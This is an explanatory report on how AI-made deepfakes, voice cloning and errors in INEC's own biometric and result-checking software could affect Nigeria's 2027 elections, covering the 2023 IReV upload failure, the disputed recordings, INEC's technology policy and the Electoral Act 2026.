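# AI threats to Nigeria's 2027 elections and the safeguards sought by INEC and Yiaga Africa

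## The warning of October 2026 and how a Nigerian election works

From 14 to 16 October 2026, Nigeria's electoral commission, the civic organisation Yiaga Africa, media organisations, technology companies and donors met in Abuja, the capital, to discuss artificial intelligence and the general elections of early 2027. They warned that deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images of real people), voice imitations and coordinated disinformation could undermine the vote. As reported in allAfrica's *INEC, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026), they asked for stronger protection of voters against such material and for people to check the findings of any AI the commission itself uses.

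### The institutions, the dates and the candidates

Nigeria's constitution establishes the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), which registers voters and runs federal and state elections, as well as area council elections in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja. Most of the procedures it must follow are in the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026), which replaced a 2022 act in February of that year.

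Joash Amupitan, a professor and Senior Advocate of Nigeria (a title for senior barristers), has chaired the commission since October 2025. Many Nigerians had stopped trusting it by the time he took over. In an INEC (2026) statement on his November visit to Chatham House, a London institute, he conceded that the controversies of the 2023 presidential election, when the upload of results failed, had done damage from which the commission "has not yet fully recovered".

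Yiaga Africa observes elections and campaigns over how INEC runs them. It organised the Abuja forum in partnership with INEC but is also one of the commission's more persistent critics. Twenty-five days before the governorship election in Ekiti State, its executive director, Samson Itodo, publicly asked where INEC's new election rules were. Kwen reported in the newspaper Leadership that Itodo wanted to know above all what officials were to do if the electronic transmission of results broke down. INEC answered in its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026).

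Nigerians elect a president and the National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and governors and state assemblies on 6 February. In his opening speech at the forum, reported in allAfrica's *Ai Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026), Amupitan said Nigeria has more than 100 million registered voters and 176,846 polling units, an average of at least 565 voters per unit. A polling unit is the smallest voting location, where voters cast their ballots and officials count them. The units are spread across 774 local government areas in 36 states and the capital territory, and some are in riverine or insecure districts. Amupitan gave the example of Kabi, a ward in the capital territory that takes about three hours to reach and has little network coverage, which is needed to send results.

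INEC's final list in September had 18 presidential candidates, 16 men and two women, according to Premium Times' *Tinubu, Atiku, Obi, 15 others make INEC final presidential candidates' list* (2026). The commission posted an updated list on 31 October. A Deutsche Welle report, carried by allAfrica as *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), treats three candidates as the main contenders: President Bola Tinubu of the All Progressives Congress, who is seeking re-election; Atiku Abubakar of the African Democratic Congress, a former vice president; and Peter Obi of the Nigeria Democratic Congress. The party labels come from Leadership.

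### The path of one vote

To vote, a citizen must be on the register. Anyone aged 18 or over can start the application on INEC's website but must then appear in person with a birth certificate, a passport or a National Identification Number. An official records the applicant's fingerprints and face on a tablet. The automated biometric identification system (ABIS) then searches the register for people who have registered twice, which is an offence. *Innovations in Electoral Technology* (2025), INEC's handbook of its systems, says in its glossary that ABIS is meant to "detect and eliminate duplicate voter registrations". But if the system matches the records of two people who merely resemble each other, eliminating one record takes away somebody's vote. Registration has to stop at least 90 days before an election, which for the presidential vote meant 18 October at the latest.

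On election day, a voter may vote only at her own polling unit. The presiding officer, who is in charge of the unit, first accredits her by confirming that she is the person in the register. The officer uses the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a device that checks her fingerprint or face. INEC has lowered the maximum number of voters per device from 1,250 to 850, so larger units will get more than one device.

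Under the Electoral Act, if this machine fails and no replacement arrives, INEC must cancel the election in that polling unit. It must hold a new one within 24 hours if the missing votes could substantially affect the outcome. By contrast, a party agent's accusation of impersonation is not enough to stop someone from voting. The presiding officer notes the accusation beside the voter's name, and the agent must substantiate it in court.

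Once the device has accepted a voter, no software is used to cast or count her vote. She receives a paper ballot, marks it in private and drops it into a box in full view of the public, which Nigerian law calls an "open secret ballot". After the poll closes, the presiding officer counts the ballots at the unit, and a candidate or party agent can demand one recount.

The officer then enters each candidate's votes on Form EC8A, the polling unit's paper result sheet, and signs and stamps it. Candidates or their agents countersign if they are present. The officer also announces the result on the spot, so anyone there can compare it with what appears later. The sheet is the most important document in the process, but its validity also depends on a figure produced by software, the number of voters accredited at the unit. If the votes cast exceed that number, the presiding officer must cancel the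 unit's result.

After the sheet is signed, the presiding officer also uses the BVAS device to send a scan of it to the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), a public website where anyone can look up a polling unit's result. The scan shows figures that people have counted and written down. For 2027, INEC has added an electronic version of the form, the EEC8A, which blocks the upload if the figures typed into it do not match the paper, according to allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026).

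The upload is now a legal duty, and an officer who wilfully neglects it risks a fine or at least six months in prison. But if transmission fails because of "communication failure", the signed Form EC8A remains the primary source for adding up and declaring the result. The Act does not define the term, and a legal analysis by OAL points out that it could mean a complete absence of network or merely an intermittent connection. The Guardian Nigeria's *Electoral Act 2026* says that once an official invokes this exception, anything on the portal serves only to corroborate the paper form. It predicts that election tribunals will at first disagree about how anyone could prove that the official was wrong to invoke it.

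The IReV portal displays election results but is not where Nigeria counts its votes. When the law passed, the Senate's leader, Opeyemi Bamidele, stressed that the portal "is not a collation platform", as quoted in Advocate.ng's *Electoral Act 2026*. Collation, the stepwise adding up of polling-unit results until an official can declare a winner, happens elsewhere and largely by hand. The presiding officer delivers the result and the election materials under guard, and party agents may come along. For a presidential election, officials then add up the figures at the ward, local government area, state and national levels.

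Before announcing a total, a collation officer must confirm that the number of accredited voters agrees with what BVAS recorded and that the votes agree with what the polling units transmitted. If somebody disputes a result, the officer must consult the original result sheet, the accreditation device, the accreditation data sent from the unit and the transmitted result. The Act doesn't rank these four. The signed sheet clearly comes first when the network has failed, but when the upload worked and the portal shows something different from the sheet, the officer has to judge. *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet by the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC) in Abuja, calls this discretion a weak point because officers may apply the checks unevenly. Amupitan has similar worries about this stage. He said in London that a review after 2023 traced the worst failures in handling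 results to the collation centres, not the polling units. An officer who intentionally collates or announces a false result faces at least ten years in prison.

In his forum speech, Amupitan described algorithms that could flag arithmetical inconsistencies, unusual patterns and poor images in uploaded result sheets before INEC's internal results system accepts them. He presented them as an addition to human oversight and the legal steps for declaring a result.

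In the last step, a returning officer declares the candidate with the most votes the winner, provided that the candidate also meets the constitution's conditions for the office. INEC may review a declaration within seven days if its own officials report that the returning officer made it under duress or knowingly breached the collation procedure.

"Algorithms will not, and must never, decide the 2027 vote," Amupitan told the forum. The law supports him on the final stages, where a person adds up the votes and a person declares the winner. But ABIS and BVAS affect who gets to vote, and the accreditation total can void a polling unit's result. A software error at those points could deprive a candidate of votes even though no algorithm chose the winner.

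### Deceiving voters, and mistakes in the commission's own software

The forum's warnings rest on a few terms that newspapers tend to use loosely.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. According to the Deutsche Welle report, deepfakes that falsely linked candidates to terrorism spread widely on social media before the 2023 election.

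Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. It is a kind of deepfake worth naming separately because a voice message has no face or background that might reveal the forgery. Participants in Abuja listed fabricated electoral announcements among the threats. One example would be a cloned voice of INEC's chairman telling voters in one state that their election had moved to the following week.

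The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Akintunde Babatunde, who heads the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Abuja, described a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed that the clips had been manipulated. Babatunde considers this a deeper danger than the fakes themselves, because voters may begin to doubt authentic information simply from knowing that convincing fakes are possible.

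Human oversight means that a person with the authority to overrule the software makes the decision. If ABIS reports that two entries in the register belong to the same woman, an official compares the records and decides whether to remove one. The official's authority matters because someone who has to confirm hundreds of alerts a day, or who needs a superior's permission to reject one, takes part in the procedure but hardly oversees it.

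The first three terms concern other people's use of AI to mislead voters. The fourth concerns mistakes in the AI that INEC itself uses, a threat that got less attention in the headlines. Participants in Abuja cautioned that errors in matching fingerprints and faces, or in reading figures off result sheets, could affect people's right to vote and damage the credibility of the results.

The two threats affect an election at different points. A fabricated video can influence whether people vote, whom they choose and, later, whether they believe the result that INEC declares, but it cannot change a number on a signed Form EC8A. A false match in ABIS can harm a voter who has never seen a deepfake, and she may learn of it only when she looks for her name. To counter fabrications, INEC depends largely on technology platforms, newsrooms and political parties, over which it has limited power. It can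 test its own software, open it to outside auditors or switch it off.

An attack on INEC's servers falls between the two. Amupitan warned of attempts to overload the commission's systems or break into them by guessing passwords, and said that AI could help detect both. An attacker who took IReV offline on the evening of 16 January would leave the signed sheets untouched, and collation could go ahead from the paper if the outage counted as a communication failure. But the public would lose its easiest way to check a forged result sheet against the real one.

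Deception can also target the commission rather than voters. INEC's preliminary register for 2027 reportedly contains pictures that look AI-generated, as well as duplicate names and people who have died since the last election. If applicants or officials added fabricated pictures to the register, INEC failed to catch them. Amupitan has said the commission is investigating.

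## The 2023 election: results not uploaded and disputed recordings

On 25 February 2023, Nigerians elected a president and a National Assembly. After the polls closed, presiding officers photographed their result sheets and tried to send them to IReV. According to INEC, the Senate and House of Representatives sheets went through, but the presidential sheets did not, and nearly five hours passed before the first one appeared online.

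INEC declared Bola Tinubu the winner. The regional figures in INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024) add up to 8.79 million votes for him, 6.98 million for Atiku Abubakar and 6.10 million for Peter Obi. The same three men are the main contenders for 2027, so anyone who felt cheated in 2023 will see much the same contest, run by the same commission.

### The evening of 25 February

INEC had spent two and a half years raising expectations of the portal. It first used IReV in August 2020, for a by-election in Nasarawa State, and then in 105 further elections, three of them for governor. For 2023, INEC planned to put the sheets online right after the count so that the public could check the later totals against them. Falsified totals were an old complaint, and even the Supreme Court later described the earlier manual system as one that "encouraged and facilitated falsification and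 manipulation of results".

Around 4 pm, field staff began telling INEC that presidential result sheets would not upload. At 7 pm, Yiaga Africa wrote on Twitter that counting had ended in several polling units but no presidential results were online. Peoples Gazette (2023), a Nigerian news site, reported that the whole portal had collapsed and gone offline for several hours. In another story, the site showed an illegible result sheet and noted that INEC's spokesman, Festus Okoye, had not immediately answered its questions about the delay.

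INEC eventually blamed a technical glitch. Opposition parties rejected this and alleged foul play in favour of Tinubu's All Progressives Congress, as Leadership reported.

### A contest that belonged to no state

INEC gave a detailed explanation in the report it published a year after the vote. The portal's software files each result sheet in a folder and organises the folders by state. Before the vote, INEC had created 470 contests in its database: 109 for Senate seats, 360 for House seats and one for the presidency. It linked each Senate and House contest to a state, but it linked the presidential contest to none because that contest covers the whole country.

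When a presiding officer sent a Senate result sheet, the software looked up the state, built a folder and stored the image. It found no state for the presidential sheet sent by the same officer from the same device, so it could not build a folder and returned a server error.

INEC's technicians wrote a fix, and the first presidential sheet reached the portal at 8.55 pm. But the devices had kept the failed uploads in a queue, and the backlog now slowed the servers. Devices had to be on and connected to the internet to send their queues, but some presiding officers had already left their polling units and turned their devices off or taken them out of coverage. INEC had to track these officers down and ask them to switch the devices back on. Some results did not arrive until the next day.

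This explanation is specific, and it fits the fact that uploads failed for one contest but worked for two others on the same devices. It also explains how the fault could have gone unnoticed through 106 earlier elections, which were by-elections and other local or state votes, each held within a single state or the capital territory. INEC had never used IReV in a presidential election before.

If INEC's account of the glitch is right, uploading a single dummy presidential result sheet the week before the election would have produced the same error, though the commission attributed the glitch to "inherent complexity" that was "difficult to anticipate and mitigate". INEC says it has since added further quality checks to its tests before each election.

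INEC's account is harder to judge because it comes from the organisation at fault. The *Country Profile* of Nigeria by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, also gives a configuration error as the cause and adds that the portal became slow and unstable. However, the profile draws mainly on interviews with the commission's own AI experts, so it provides little independent confirmation. Peoples Gazette reported on election day that only a few of the legislative uploads were succeeding, whereas INEC found no problem with them. If the Gazette was right, the fault was broader than a missing link to a state. The server logs could settle this, since they should show how many Senate and House sheets arrived between 4 pm and 8.55 pm.

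None of this rules out foul play, but that allegation needs separate evidence. A delay in publishing the result sheets does not itself change any votes. It would help someone cheat mainly by giving them time to alter figures during collation, before the public could check those figures against the sheets.

### What INEC's officials said in November 2026

Two senior INEC officials returned to the subject in November 2026, and their accounts differ from the one in the commission's report.

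Victoria Eta-Messi, INEC's director of voter education and publicity, told an online discussion organised by Yiaga Africa on 26 November that the volume of data from the presidential election had contributed to the failure, according to a Premium Times article carried by allAfrica. She said INEC needed a nationwide rehearsal, which it had scheduled for 28 November, because the state elections held since 2023 had produced far less data.

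Upload volume could explain the problems in the second half of the evening, when the backlog slowed the servers, but not those in the first half. Each polling unit produced one sheet for the president, one for the Senate and one for the House, so the two legislative contests together should have generated about twice as much traffic as the presidential one. Yet by INEC's account, the legislative sheets uploaded without trouble while every presidential sheet failed. The backlog itself resulted largely from the configuration fault, which had held back hours of uploads.

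Inibehe Effiong, a lawyer and commentator who took part in the same discussion, did not accept the official explanation. He said he had no scientific basis for believing that INEC failed because it had never run a nationwide mock exercise. He also complained that the commission had taken too long to explain itself and that its former chairman, Mahmood Yakubu, had been arrogant when people raised the matter at the national collation centre. Effiong said the portal matters because it "allows the commission to fact-check itself".

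INEC's own report supports him on the narrow point. The fault it describes had nothing to do with scale, and one test upload would have revealed it. Eta-Messi's practical conclusion still holds, though, because a full rehearsal of a presidential election would also have exposed the missing link. Effiong's complaint about the delay is harder to answer. A detailed explanation on election night might have persuaded some doubters, but by February 2024 the courts had finished with the case and most people had made up their minds.

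Two weeks earlier, however, Amupitan had told his London audience that the worst failures of 2023 happened at the collation centres. Collation officers had no part in sending the sheets to IReV, so this does not explain the missing uploads. But it makes them look worse, because if results were most likely to go wrong at the centres, the public lost its means of checking them at the stage where checks were most needed.

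According to INEC, Amupitan also conceded that some of the sheets that reached the portal in 2023 were inaccurate or showed more votes than accredited voters. An upload proves only that an officer sent a picture of a sheet, and the figures on it may still be wrong. INEC's new upload checks are meant to stop such sheets before they reach the public.

### The Supreme Court and the weight of the portal

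Atiku and his party at the time, the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP), challenged the result in court. The Court of Appeal, which hears presidential petitions first, dismissed their case in September 2023. On 26 October, seven Supreme Court justices unanimously dismissed their appeal in *Atiku v. I.N.E.C. (No. 2)* (2023).

The justices held that IReV is not a collation system, so its failure does not stop collation. Under INEC's guidelines, a collation officer uses the paper copy from the level below and turns to the transmitted result or the portal only if no paper copy exists. If those are missing too, the officer asks the police for their copy and then the party agents for theirs. Atiku had not argued that the paper sheets were missing at any level.

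INEC's failure to upload results did not by itself break the law. The Electoral Act of 2022 let the commission decide how to transfer results, and a breach of the commission's own guidelines could not void an election unless it also violated the Act. International IDEA concluded from this that INEC had no legal duty to transmit results electronically in any election, and that new procedures of this kind need a basis in statute. The 2026 Act provides one, with an exception for when communications fail.

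A petitioner had to show that a breach of the Act, however clear, had substantially affected the result. Justice Uwani Abba Aji pointed out that this meant overturning Tinubu's lead of 1.8 million votes, and advised lawyers to argue such cases with arithmetic. Atiku offered no alternative count. Several of his witnesses agreed under cross-examination that officials had sorted the votes, signed the forms, announced the results and given copies to the party agents and the police.

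The court also accepted evidence about a polling unit only from someone who had been there, and it rejected what state and national party agents said about units they had not visited. A petitioner had to file the petition and the witnesses' statements within 21 days of the declaration of the result.

These rules make it very hard to win a case over a portal failure. When the portal fails, voters lose a way to find out whether somebody has changed the figures. To prove that somebody did, a party needs its own witnesses and copies of the results from a great many polling units within three weeks. Parties with agents everywhere can manage this, at least in principle. INEC relied on the same copies when it argued in its report that the glitch had not damaged the credibility of the election. It said that agents and security officers had copies and that officials had posted the results at the polling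 units. That is a fair point about the parties, but it was less help to a citizen who wanted to check another town's result on election night.

In the lead judgment, Justice John Okoro said that the IReV portal's failure "may also reduce confidence of the voting public", according to Channels TV's *IReV Failure May Reduce Voters’ Confidence, Says S’Court* (2023). Officials had promoted the portal as a guarantee of transparency, but under the ruling it guaranteed very little in law.

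### Two recordings

Besides the result sheets, two audio recordings were disputed in 2023, one from just before the presidential vote and one from just after it. The recordings raised the problems that the Abuja forum discussed three years later.

The first recording spread on social media in the final days of the campaign. Voices presented as those of Atiku, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa and Aminu Tambuwal, then governor of Sokoto State, seemed to discuss rigging the election. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights and internet freedom, later described the clip as manipulated with AI, which could mean either that somebody generated the voices from scratch or that they altered real speech.

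The difference hardly mattered to listeners at the time. The clip matched what many Nigerians already suspected of their politicians, and it appeared when there was little time left to check it. No one knows how many people believed it or whether it changed any votes, but it is a clear example of the first danger, that people may take a fake for real.

The second recording is harder to classify. In April 2023, after INEC had declared Tinubu the winner, Peoples Gazette published what it presented as a phone call between Obi and Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of one of Nigeria's largest Pentecostal churches. The voice attributed to Obi asks for help in winning Christian votes and calls the election a "religious war". It answers the bishop with "Yes, Daddy", and Nigerians still know the recording by that phrase. Obi said the audio was fake and denied ever calling the election a religious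 war. The two sides never agreed on whether the recording was genuine.

If the recording was fabricated, Obi was the victim of a forgery that could inflame relations between Christians and Muslims. If it was genuine, his denial is a case of the liar's dividend, which researchers have since studied in experiments. The denial doesn't settle the question, because a candidate would have said much the same thing in either case. Voice-cloning services were already on sale to the public in early 2023, so a fake was at least technically possible.

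Phone company records would show whether the two men spoke at the relevant time, though not what they said. The original file would be more useful to an audio analyst than the compressed copies that people forward on WhatsApp. A disputed result sheet is easier to check than a private phone call because the police and the party agents hold signed copies of the sheet.

The Atiku clip appeared before the presidential vote and could have influenced it. The Obi recording appeared after the vote, while he was challenging the result in court, but it could still have affected how people judged him and the election.

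### Trust before and after

Trust in INEC was already low before the uploads failed. In 2022, Afrobarometer, a pan-African survey network, found that only about a quarter of Nigerians trusted the commission somewhat or a lot. The survey predates the election, so it does not measure how much trust the failure destroyed, but it suggests that many who suspected fraud in February 2023 were already inclined to.

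A joint observer mission by the National Democratic Institute (NDI) in Washington and the International Republican Institute gave the sceptics further reasons for doubt. It credited Nigeria with some advances in the transparency of results but concluded that the elections "fell short of citizens' legitimate and reasonable expectations". It listed technological and communications failures by INEC among the causes, along with political violence and divisive rhetoric by the parties.

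European Union observers reached the same conclusion as critics, that the elections had not been well run, transparent or inclusive, according to NDR's *Furore Over EU Mission's 2023 Election Report as FG Rejects Findings*. The federal government rejected the observers' report as biased, while the PDP and Obi's Labour Party saw merit in it. The reactions closely followed party lines, so the report probably changed few minds about who had won.

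Qosim Suleiman, a Premium Times journalist who took part in the discussion with Eta-Messi and Effiong, said that the people he had spoken to worried less about the BVAS device than about whether the results would be uploaded, allAfrica reported. That is one reporter's impression rather than a survey, but it fits what happened, since most voters had seen the device work in person before the portal failed publicly.

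Amupitan's case for trusting INEC now rests on the elections it has held since he took over. Anambra's 2021 governorship election took about five days to conclude. He said in London that under his leadership INEC declared the results in both Anambra and Osun the day after voting, and that observers saw a clear improvement in Osun. These are real gains in speed and organisation, but state elections could not have revealed the fault that INEC blames for 2023, which affects only elections that are not assigned to a single state.

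Social media users claimed that the phone number of INEC's chairman, Amupitan, was linked to a controversial account on X, and critics questioned his neutrality. Amupitan says he has never had an X account and cites an independent forensic review. He has referred the matter to the police and the Department of State Services, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, but people who already distrust the government are unlikely to believe either agency.

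## Rules for election technology and false content, 2025 to 2026

By the time the Abuja forum met in October 2026, INEC had an AI unit, a technology policy with a section on AI, and plans for four new AI tools. The National Assembly had also passed a new Electoral Act. INEC's own rules deal almost entirely with software the commission uses. Nigeria relies on general offences, such as publishing false statements about a candidate, to deal with fabricated recordings.

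### The AI Division

INEC approved the AI Division at a weekly meeting on 22 May 2025 and placed it in the department for information and communication technology (ICT). Oloniruha reported the announcement for the News Agency of Nigeria in *INEC creates AI division to harness elections*. Sam Olumekun, a national commissioner, said the division would coordinate INEC's technology investments, use data to support decisions and help manage risks. He mentioned concern about fake news and manipulated content, but most of the tasks he listed were about running elections more efficiently.

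In practice the division mainly advises other departments, according to International IDEA's profile of Nigeria. When a department reports an operational problem, the division works out whether AI could help and drafts a proposal that defines the tool's purpose, its limits and its legal or ethical risks. INEC wants the division to eventually build such tools itself, to reduce reliance on vendors.

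Eighteen months later, INEC gave priority to fabricated content. In a speech his press secretary delivered for him on 25 November 2026, Amupitan said the commission was getting better at detecting deepfakes, synthetic voices and fabricated videos. allAfrica's *INEC Sets Up AI Unit to Combat Election Misinformation* (2026) presented the division as newly created to respond to this threat. Seven weeks before the presidential election, readers could easily have mistaken an existing unit for a new safeguard.

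### What INEC's technology policy requires

INEC's *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment* (2025), or PETAD, took effect on 25 September 2025, shortly before Amupitan took over. It applies to INEC's members, staff, vendors and partners, but not to political parties or social media companies, so it can't stop anyone from publishing a fake video.

PETAD covers ordinary software and hardware as well as AI. Section 3P adds seven requirements for AI. INEC must use AI ethically and transparently, and every application must comply with national law and international standards. AI systems for accrediting voters, monitoring elections or collating results need rigorous tests of their accuracy and resistance to attack. AI must complement human decisions. INEC must also periodically audit its models for biases that could disadvantage a group of voters, secure election data with encryption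 and access controls, and keep improving its systems after each election.

The most important of these rules for voters is that AI must not "replace or supplant" human decision-making. It also requires INEC to build in human verification so that automated errors do not affect the election. But the policy does not say who should verify the software's output, what information that person needs or how much time they should have.

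**Testing.** Before rolling out new technology nationally, INEC must pilot it in real elections, log any problems, and have the full commission approve a formal report on the pilot. These requirements would apply to the automated check on result sheets that INEC is introducing for 2027.

The rule is sensible, but INEC used IReV in 106 real elections without discovering the fault it blames for 2023. To catch such a fault, a pilot has to reproduce the type of contest as well as the technology, which PETAD does not require.

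One clause of PETAD requires all data to stay on infrastructure that INEC owns. Another lets the commission approve cloud-based or third-party systems, which seems to be an exception to the first, but PETAD sets no conditions for granting it. PETAD also requires INEC to own the source code and technical designs of its systems, which should make it easier to replace a vendor or examine a disputed decision.

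PETAD requires INEC to publish manuals, guidelines and audit findings "regularly". In September 2026, Amupitan said INEC was carrying out a comprehensive audit of its election technology, according to News Central's *2027 Polls*. Because the policy requires only regular publication, INEC could wait until after the vote to publish the findings without clearly breaking it. The duty doesn't expressly cover reports on pilots, which might tell voters more about whether a new system was ready.

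PETAD contains no penalties. Its principles commit INEC to holding everyone who operates its technology accountable, but the policy does not specify how. It also sets no maximum error rate, so the commission could describe a system as accurate without stating how often it fails. INEC's Information Technology and Voter Registry Committee, which reports to the commission, is responsible for oversight.

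The policy also does not require INEC to tell a voter that software has flagged her record, and it gives her no right to appeal. She has to rely instead on the Electoral Act, which requires INEC to display the register for seven days and accept claims and objections for 14 days after that. A voter whose name is missing can file a claim, which a revision officer decides. She then has seven days to appeal to the Resident Electoral Commissioner, who heads INEC's office in the state and whose decision is final. This process helps only voters who check the register in time, and both officials answer to INEC.

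The Data Protection Act of 2023 may also protect voters. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A voter whom software removed from the register would have a strong argument that the removal violated this right. If an official had approved the removal, however, INEC could reply that the decision was not purely automated, even if the official had barely looked at it.

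In the posted copy of PETAD, the date of signing is blank above the name of Mahmood Yakubu, the chairman at the time. The numbering in the section on data skips from ii to iv, so a requirement may be missing. It is odd for a policy on transparent technology to be posted in this form, though a complete, signed copy may well exist.

PETAD also cites as part of its authority the Electoral Act of 2022, which the 2026 Act repealed. The repeal probably matters less than it seems, because the policy also relies on the constitution, which lets INEC regulate its own procedure, and the 2026 Act again empowers the commission to issue regulations and guidelines.

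### Four pilots and a proposed committee

INEC set out what it wants to build in an AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2027. International IDEA describes four pilot projects in it.

AskINEC is a chatbot for voters. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches documents that INEC has approved and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. This makes invented answers less likely but still possible, and voters might trust a wrong date from an official chatbot more than a rumour on WhatsApp. INEC has a procedure for correcting misleading answers, with quicker action on urgent ones. The first version is in English, and INEC plans to add Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, as well as voice search for people with impaired vision.

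The INEC Disinformation Detection Platform would scan social media and news sites in real time, flag suspicious items and alert fact-checkers and election observers. It would also give INEC's leaders a dashboard and trend analysis. None of the planned features would let INEC delete a post. INEC would still have an obvious conflict of interest, because many false claims about an election are about the commission, as are many justified complaints. A human reviewer would have to distinguish an invented result sheet from a citizen's genuine photograph of a flawed one.

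INEC is also considering a logistics engine that would forecast how many people and materials each polling unit needs, plan delivery routes and predict turnout. The fourth pilot lets staff search INEC's policies and archives and get answers with sources. International IDEA describes this system as cloud-hosted, so it would need the commission's approval under PETAD.

A mistake by any of these tools could cause trouble, but they affect votes less directly than ABIS and the automated check on result sheets. Neither of those two systems is among the pilots, so rules for the pilots alone would miss the applications that matter most.

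The Information Technology and Voter Registry Committee reviews AI proposals from the ICT department, and the full commission has to approve them. INEC has proposed a separate AI Oversight and Ethics Committee that would include staff from four departments, an AI consultant and civil society representatives. It would also receive early complaints and feedback. This would improve on a purely internal review, particularly if the outside members could publish their objections. But the committee can't check anything while it is only a proposal, and International IDEA does not describe it as already at work.

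INEC calls its approach to disclosure "guided transparency". It intends to explain what its systems do and publish the results of independent tests, but withhold some technical details that an attacker could exploit. It is also working with the Nigeria Computer Society and the Nigerian Society of Engineers on independent reviews. Reviewers must comply with the Data Protection Act because some of the systems contain voters' fingerprints and photographs.

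INEC has good reasons not to publish everything about a system that attackers may target, but people outside the commission cannot judge a test result without knowing what the testers tried. INEC could publish error rates, the number of records tested and the types of failure without revealing its security arrangements. PETAD gives preference to open-source software or open architecture, partly for transparency, so INEC needs to explain why any particular detail should stay secret.

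The participants in Abuja were not satisfied with these documents. They recommended that INEC publish an AI governance framework specifically for elections, according to allAfrica's *Yiaga Africa, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Election Manipulation* (2026).

### The Electoral Act 2026

The new Act came out of the dispute over the 2023 uploads and the old Act's lack of a binding duty to transmit results. *A Review of the Legal Framework Governing Electoral Processes and Technological Integration* (Ibrahim and Yahaya, 2026) points to another Supreme Court case on the same question, *Oyetola v INEC*.

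The Senate at first refused to make electronic transmission of results mandatory. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026) compared the Senate's position with the House of Representatives' proposal and considered which would serve citizens better. On 10 February 2026 the Senate accepted mandatory transmission with a fallback to paper, as allAfrica's *Senate Amends Electoral Act to Accommodate Electronic Transmission of Results With Conditions* (2026) reported. The Act is dated 18 February.

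Vanguard reported that Senate President Godswill Akpabio defended the fallback by pointing to places "where there may not be any network". Poor coverage is a real problem at remote polling units, and voiding every result that wasn't uploaded would discard the votes of people who live there. But it is hard to make an exception for those units without giving officials elsewhere an excuse not to upload results.

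#### Section 60: sending the result

Section 60 makes the upload to IReV compulsory but sets no time limit. An officer who sent the results sheet the next morning might therefore comply, although the public would have lost the chance to compare it with the early totals. If communication fails, the signed Form EC8A is the fallback, but OAL, a law firm, notes that the Act does not settle whether server congestion counts as a communication failure.

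By INEC's account, the devices could reach the portal in 2023, but the portal's software could not file the presidential sheets. That would ordinarily be called a server error, not a communication failure. If it happened again, a presiding officer might see only that the upload had failed, not why. The Act has no rule for transmission that fails for reasons other than a communication failure. Officials would probably continue with the paper forms, and the parties would argue about it in court.

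A party that doubted the excuse would struggle to disprove it. According to The Guardian Nigeria's legal analysis, the petitioner has the burden of proof, but the Act does not require the officer to document the failure. Tribunals could presume that the electronic record is right, or make whoever claims a failure prove it, but the Act does not clearly support either approach, according to the analysis. INEC could help by requiring officers to record the time of each attempt, the error message and the network status. The devices may already store some of this.

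Nigeria's gazetted text also has a drafting problem. It places the duty to upload results to IReV in section 60(3), but the collation rules require officers to compare totals with results transmitted under sections 60(4) and 60(5). Section 60(4) covers counting and announcing the result at the polling unit, and section 60(5) covers sending it to the next level of collation. A lawyer could therefore argue that a collation officer need not consult the portal, though a court might reject such a literal reading.

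#### Section 47: recognising the voter

Section 47 makes machine accreditation compulsory. A voter must bring her permanent voter's card, and the presiding officer must check her details with BVAS or another device INEC chose. If the device breaks down, the Act provides for a replacement and, where necessary, a new election at the unit.

Adisa (2026), in *When Nigeria's Election Technology Cannot Recognize the Voter*, points out that the rules provide no remedy for a voter whom a working device fails to recognise. Under INEC's 2022 guidelines, a voter could not vote after three failed attempts, but the officer had to record a "Failed Accreditation" in the register. INEC has since replaced those guidelines, but according to Adisa, its public explanation is still that BVAS locks out anyone whose fingerprints and face do not match.

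The PETAD policy lists voter accreditation among the uses of AI and requires human verification to stop automated errors from affecting the election. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the position of a presiding officer who recognises a voter from her photograph in the register but apparently has no power to let her vote.

INEC's lock stops officers from overruling the device to let impostors vote or to invent voters after the polls close. A limited exception might avoid both dangers. INEC could, for example, require party agents to countersign each manual accreditation, and could investigate any polling unit with unusually many. Section 47 as it stands may leave little room for this, since it requires voters to be verified with a device. INEC could at least count the people it turns away.

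#### Rules that courts may not enforce

Many details are in INEC's regulations rather than the Act. Section 70 requires the commission to publish its election guidelines in the official gazette. *Group seeks gazzetting of INEC election regulations* (Daniel, 2026), published on 4 August 2026, reported a complaint by the civic group KDI that no gazetted version existed. INEC had already issued the 2026 regulations on its website, but KDI considered the legal framework incomplete until they were gazetted.

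Even a properly published rule may have little effect in court. Section 138 still bars challenges to an election based only on a breach of INEC's directives, a rule that counted against Atiku's petition. Critics quoted in allAfrica's *Landmines in Electoral Act Ahead of 2027 Polls* listed this among the provisions that could weaken transparency. If a court finds that a petition rests on grounds outside the Act, it must order the petitioner to pay at least 10 million naira and the lawyer at least 5 million.

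So if INEC rolled out an AI system nationally without the pilot report that PETAD requires, a losing candidate could not overturn the result on that basis alone, and trying could be expensive. The rule protects elections from challenges over trivial mistakes, but it also means that PETAD depends largely on INEC's willingness to follow it.

### Which laws could reach a fabricated recording

The 154 sections of the Electoral Act that precede its definitions do not mention artificial intelligence or deepfakes. INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for Political Parties, 2026* (2026) count internet advertising and social media as campaigning and ban abusive language and hate speech, but their rules on campaigns do not mention AI, so a party does not have to label a synthetic video, for instance.

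A malicious deepfake can still be illegal. Most of the harm comes from what a fake leads people to believe, and several offences in the Act apply to falsehoods regardless of how they were made.

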